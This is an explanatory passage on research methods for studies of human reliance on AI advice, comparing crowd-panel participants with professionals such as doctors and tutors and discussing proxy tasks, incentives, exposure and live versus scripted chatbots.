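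Using panel members in place of professionals is standard practice. In Raees and Papangelis's April 2026 review, 20 of the 22 reliance studies used lay users or crowd workers. In 45% of the studies the task did not match the participants' expertise, and about half acknowledged the limitation. All 22 measure appropriate reliance from behaviour, so the share may be lower elsewhere, particularly in medicine.

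Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, surveyed more than 80 earlier papers. Most of the tasks came from high-stakes fields such as criminal justice, medicine and finance, but the participants were seldom experts. Researchers often chose a task because a dataset was available, so many studies asked people to predict reoffending, which has popular public datasets, and few looked at hiring, where data was scarce.

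### When the task is a stand-in too

Some experiments replace both the intended users and the decision those users would make. They use a proxy task, in which participants predict what the AI will decide instead of making their own decision. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, compared such a task with a real decision. Mechanical Turk workers saw 24 plates of food, and the question was whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. In one experiment, participants saw the true fat content and predicted the AI's answer, while in the other they saw the AI's recommendation and gave their own answer. The simulated AI explained its answers with either four similar plates or a list of the main ingredients, and each participant saw both kinds of explanation.

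| | Predicting the AI's answer (183 people) | Deciding with the AI's help (65 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Trust with similar plates (1–5) | 3.55 | 3.44 |
| Trust with ingredient lists (1–5) | 3.40 | 3.68 |
| Preferred explanation | Similar plates (62%) | Ingredient lists (63%) |
| Accuracy when the AI erred, similar plates | 40% | 63% |
| Accuracy when the AI erred, ingredient lists | 41% | 48% |

People's preferences reversed between the proxy task and the decision task. Nothing in the proxy task's results indicated that seeing similar plates would help people catch the AI's errors. In the decision task, people preferred and trusted the explanation with which they caught fewer errors, so a researcher who relied on the questionnaire would have picked the worse design. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

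They suggest that a proxy task forces people to study the explanation, which they can ignore when they have a decision to make. A small follow-up supports this: 8 of the 11 people who did the decision task while thinking aloud preferred the similar plates, as in the proxy task. Talking through each case probably made them pay more attention to the explanations.

Participants in both experiments came from the same panel, so a difference between lay people and professionals cannot explain the reversal. Recruiting professionals would not fix the problem of asking participants the wrong question.

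Real decisions also differ in what the AI contributes. Lai and colleagues separate tasks in which the AI imitates human judgement, such as recognising objects in photographs, from those in which it finds patterns that people struggle to see, such as signs of a fake review. In imitation tasks, the AI may mostly correct lapses of attention. In pattern-finding tasks, people working alone may do little better than chance and so have much more reason to rely on the AI. A reliance rate measured on one kind of task is therefore weak evidence about the other, even for the same participants.

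### Lay people and professionals on the same task

The most direct evidence comes from giving both groups the same cases. Chen and colleagues did this in the tutoring experiment described earlier, with 48 Prolific members and 47 trained tutors. The figures with AI below are averages over all four displays, whereas the earlier ones covered only the display that showed the AI's verdict alone.

| | Prolific members | Tutors |
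|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without AI | 71% | 70% |
| Accuracy with AI | 76% | 72% |
| Wrong answers on the AI's error cases, without AI | 54% | 52% |
| Wrong answers on the AI's error cases, with AI | 80% | 70% |

The AI raised accuracy by about 4 points for Prolific members and 2 for tutors. Its errors again lowered accuracy more among Prolific members (26 points against 18). Chen and colleagues conclude that tutors too often overrode good advice. But the difference in benefit was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.34). The tutors were also no better at the task alone and were 17 years younger on average, so the comparison is a poor test of expertise. A study of Prolific members alone would have got the direction of the AI's effects on tutors right but might have overstated their size.

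Two studies on a fictitious drug found much the same bias in both groups. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2025), in *The combined effect of patient classification systems and availability of resources*, asked anonymous internet users to treat invented patients whom a classification system had labelled as highly or barely sensitive to the drug. Participants mostly trusted the labels, although the labels were meaningless and participants could have discovered this from the patients' recoveries.

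Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, then gave almost the same task to doctors recruited through Prolific and told them that an AI had produced the labels. Each doctor saw 60 patients, decided whether to treat each one and learned whether the patient recovered. In the first experiment, 70% of treated and 20% of untreated patients recovered, whatever their label. The 105 doctors treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. They rated the drug's effectiveness at 70 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, though the correct rating was 50 for both. In the second experiment the drug did nothing, but 118 doctors still rated it at 68 for the first group and 47 for the second.

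The doctors' own choices limited the evidence they saw. Someone who treats 89% of 30 patients leaves only about three untreated, which is too few to judge how many would have recovered without treatment.

This agreement between lay people and doctors is weaker evidence about expertise than it seems. Vinas and colleagues invented the disease and the drug so that prior knowledge would not affect the answers, which also removed most of the doctors' advantage in knowledge. Doctors could still have used their training in weighing evidence, and it did not protect them. But the result does not show how they would treat a familiar disease, and Vinas and colleagues advise caution about applying it to real clinical decisions.

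Training seems to matter more when medical knowledge can help. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 623 lay people tell melanomas from harmless moles and 153 primary care physicians diagnose a wider range of skin conditions. Each person judged 12 images. When the AI was wrong, lay people's accuracy fell by 15 points if they saw only its prediction and confidence, and by 21 points if a language model also explained the prediction. Physicians' accuracy hardly changed. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes the effect as fading sharply, though not completely, with clinical training.

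The two tasks differ too much for that comparison to be strong evidence, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge. Lay people chose between two answers and were right 70% of the time alone, so bad advice could lower their accuracy a lot. Physicians typed a diagnosis, and their first answer was right in only 11.5% of cases, so their accuracy could not fall much. If a physician replaced a wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis, the accuracy score would not show that they had followed the AI.

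Xu and colleagues therefore gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. The share of "deferential" participants, who were right only when the AI was right, was about 7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians (95% interval 0.4 to 13). This is better evidence, but the measure reflects skill as well as reliance on the AI. A physician who ignored the AI and was right on 11.5% of cases would have a 78% chance of getting two of the AI's error cases wrong, and those errors would look like deference.

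Two other medical studies differ slightly on how much experience matters. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, medical students accepted a simulated AI's errors most often, and the least experienced physicians came next. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, 223 dermatologists lost 7 points of accuracy when the advice was wrong, and early-career dermatologists did not benefit significantly more than established ones. Bad advice can therefore mislead specialists too, even if they resist it better than students do.

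A reasonable guess is that professionals respond differently from lay people mainly when they know enough to recognise the AI's errors, as Nourani and colleagues' insect experts could and their novices could not. No study here tested that directly, but it is a reason to ask, before generalising from the biographies, whether a recruiter would spot errors that a Prolific member misses.

Adding a small sample of professionals helps to a limited extent. With the spread of skill assumed earlier, 46 recruiters who work both with and without the AI would be enough to detect a 6-point benefit. But comparing their benefit with that of the 200 panel members would reliably detect only a difference of about 6.5 points or more. If the recruiters' benefit came out at 4 points, researchers could not tell whether it was really smaller than the panel's.

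Researchers also need to know whether participants really have the profession they claim. Vinas and colleagues asked participants twice whether they were doctors, and none of the 241 recruits said no. This is only partly reassuring, because someone who had lied to Prolific would presumably lie again. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes a stricter check, in which the researchers rejected self-described doctors whose first answers were barely better than chance. This catches impostors, but it may also remove a few real doctors who found the cases hard, which makes the remaining sample look more skilled. A short quiz on professional knowledge before the main task would let researchers screen participants without using the outcome to choose the sample.

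### Cents in place of consequences

Recruiting professionals for an experiment does not reproduce the stakes they face at work. The doctors in *Adjust for Trust*, for example, earned $2 plus 10 cents for each correct decision.

A bonus of that size gives participants little reason to check the AI. At the biography study's rate of pay, half a minute is worth 10 cents. If an extra half minute of reading raises the chance of a correct answer by 10 percentage points, a 10-cent bonus adds only 1 cent to a participant's average earnings for that time. The bonus would have to be $1 per correct answer, or up to $40 per participant, for the extra reading to break even.

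The low stakes in panel studies suggest that they overstate overreliance, and Raees and Papangelis cite evidence that people rely on wrong advice less when a correct answer is worth more to them. But high-stakes work also brings pressures that may increase overreliance. A doctor with a full waiting room has little time to check the AI's advice, and one who wrongly overrules it may have to explain why. Buçinca and colleagues also point to research in which people avoided effortful thinking even in medical diagnosis. It is therefore uncertain whether panel studies overstate or understate overreliance.

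Lai and colleagues question whether low-stakes tasks can measure trust at all, since trusting someone normally involves having something to lose. Comparisons between displays probably generalize better than absolute rates, because all participants have the same weak incentive. But an explanation that takes effort to read may fail to help online participants but work for users who have a reason to read it.

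### Half an hour in place of months

Some changes in behaviour are too slow to show up within a single session. In the model of automation bias described earlier, agreement with the AI rises by up to 20 percentage points with exposure. With a memory parameter of 0.8, most of that rise happens in the first dozen cases. With a parameter of 0.99, agreement rises by only about 5 points over 28 cases, which most experiments would miss, and by nearly the full 20 points after 500. A professional who handles 20 cases a day would reach 500 in five weeks.

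Regular users also develop ways of working that a panel task does not allow. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) studied 20 professionals. Experts more often broke the work into parts, steered the AI and reviewed its output critically, while novices more often delegated the work and pasted in the result. People who worked in ways that preserved their own understanding tended to finish less of the task. A participant who can only accept or reject a suggestion cannot work in most of these ways.

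*Understanding Collaboration between Professional Designers and Decision-making AI* (2025) cites earlier findings that professionals have trouble fitting AI into the way they already work. An experiment shows participants the AI's suggestion whether or not they want it, but people at work may never open the tool. If they don't, they won't benefit from it, however well it performed with online participants.

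### A scripted AI in place of a conversation

Most of the designs described so far depend on researchers controlling when the AI is wrong. They can do this with a scripted AI, but they have much less control with a live chatbot.

Results for one kind of AI also may not apply to another. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in diagnosis, reports that clinicians found more cancers and precancerous growths in randomised trials where AI helped them read images. In the one randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis, access to a language model did not measurably improve physicians' reasoning, although the model did better alone. The review suggests that a flagged spot on a scan is quick to check, while checking a fluent diagnosis takes nearly as much work as making one. The biography AI also offers a conclusion, but a short biography is easy to check, so the AI's advice may be more like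 a flagged spot than a written diagnosis.

Suppose the biography researchers replace their script with a live chatbot that is also right 80% of the time. The blocks are no longer identical. If the chatbot's errors are independent, about 7% of participants will see at most one error in 20 biographies, and about 9% will see seven or more. This variation mostly adds noise, which a larger sample can offset.

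A harder problem is that participants now affect the quality of the advice. Suppose half of them ask good questions, get right answers 90% of the time and accept a quarter of the wrong ones. The other half ask poor questions, get right answers 70% of the time and accept three quarters of the wrong ones. Over 20 biographies:

| | Wrong answers seen | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Good questions | 2 | 0.5 |
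| Poor questions | 6 | 4.5 |
| Both together | 8 | 5 (63%) |

With a scripted AI, everyone would see four errors and the rate would be 50%, even though nobody would be checking more carefully. Suppose a new interface helps the second group ask better questions, so that they too see only two errors, but they still accept three quarters of them. The pooled rate falls from 63% to 50%, and the interface seems to have made people more critical. Averaging each person's rate avoids this mistake, but many people will have seen too few errors for a meaningful rate, and some will have seen none.

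Participants see few errors when an AI system is accurate. If a chatbot is right on 95% of biographies, participants will on average see one error in a block of 20 and need 80 biographies to see four. Researchers can choose cases that the system is more likely to get wrong, but participants then see a less accurate AI than they would in daily use.

As a compromise, researchers can generate several answers to each case in advance and show each participant one at random. They can then check every answer before the study, set the number of errors and estimate how much the wording matters. However, participants cannot ask follow-up questions. If the study is about the conversation itself, researchers can instruct a live chatbot to argue for a wrong answer on chosen cases, as Jones and colleagues did, and check the transcripts to confirm that it did so.

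Park, Dillmann and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in the Lab*, published guidelines in January 2026 based on four of their own studies of in-car assistants and image generators. Their 18 recommendations include:

- recording every prompt, output and delay, and marking events such as a made-up answer or a wait of more than three seconds
- preparing replacement outputs for when the system fails
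- asking participants about their experience with similar systems
- letting people try the system freely before the formal tasks
- adding questions about whether the system understood what the person meant, since ordinary usability scores mix up the interface with the luck of the output

The advice on record-keeping applies directly to decision support, because researchers cannot calculate overreliance without a record of what each participant saw. Other recommendations need care in a randomised experiment. Park and colleagues suggest adapting tasks when the system breaks down, and in one study they alternated between two image models to keep response times acceptable. If breakdowns are more common in one condition, such repairs change that condition more than the other. Researchers should decide in advance when to use a replacement and report how often they used one in each condition.

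They also recommend describing a system by what it can do rather than as an AI, so that people explore it more freely. In a study of how people respond to AI advice, omitting the AI label would remove part of what the researchers want to measure.

Few participants now meet a chatbot for the first time in an experiment, so their existing habits matter. In Park and colleagues' studies, drivers fell back on the commands they used with other voice assistants, and designers kept typing prompts when they could have sketched. Someone who uses a chatbot every day may likewise decide how far to trust the biography AI before seeing any of its suggestions. A DHInsights article on the dermatology research reports that heavier users of AI were more likely to trust its output. Random assignment spreads these habits evenly across conditions, but the estimate still describes people who have them. It may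 also become outdated quickly. Current models far surpass the GPT-4V that Xu and colleagues used, and the public has since had years more practice with chatbots.

### Where panels are the right choice

For some questions, panel members are themselves the users. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* notes that people without medical training can look up skin conditions with AI-powered search engines, and DHInsights cites a KFF poll in which one person in three used AI for health advice. For such tools, the 623 lay people in the dermatology study are a better sample than the 153 physicians. The remaining gap is that they judged strangers' moles rather than their own.

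Panels also suit questions about general mechanisms, such as whether people stick to a first impression of an AI. If a theory predicts the effect in everyone, testing it on Prolific members is fair, and failing to find it in a large sample counts against the theory. Finding it shows that the effect can happen, which is a good reason to look for it among professionals.

In the drug studies, Vinas and colleagues preregistered the experiments with internet users and made the data and materials public, then published the version with doctors a year later. Testing internet users first saves scarce participants. *Adjust for Trust* had 30 people per condition on a task open to graduates and only 20 on the task for doctors, because Prolific had fewer doctors. It makes sense to find mistakes in the instructions, estimate how much scores vary and discard hopeless designs before recruiting doctors.

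Researchers should be careful about discarding designs after testing them only on lay people. In the dermatology study, language-model explanations produced the largest gain of the four displays among lay people (7.7 points, against 4.8 for the plain prediction) but the smallest among physicians (17.7, against 25.8). The difference among physicians could be due to chance, and the two groups' tasks differed, but a team that tested only the best lay display on physicians might have missed a better option. The study with professionals should always include the plain prediction as well.

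### What a panel study can claim

If the biography experiment is well run, it supports a claim like this:

In one study, 200 Prolific members each received $5 for a 25-minute session. Suggestions from a simulated AI that was right on 80% of short biographies raised accuracy by 6 percentage points (95% interval 4 to 8) compared with no suggestions.

The sentence includes the people, the pay, the length, the AI, the task and the comparison, so readers can see how much each differs from the case they care about. The researchers could add that they expect a similar benefit for other lay people doing similar tasks, as long as they present this as a prediction.

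The same data do not support this claim:

> AI decision support helps recruiters make better hiring decisions.

No recruiter took part, and nobody made a hiring decision. Telling a teacher from a professor is also a different task from judging who would do a job well. To support that sentence, a study would need recruiters, real applications, the system the recruiters would use, and a measure of how well the people they hired performed.
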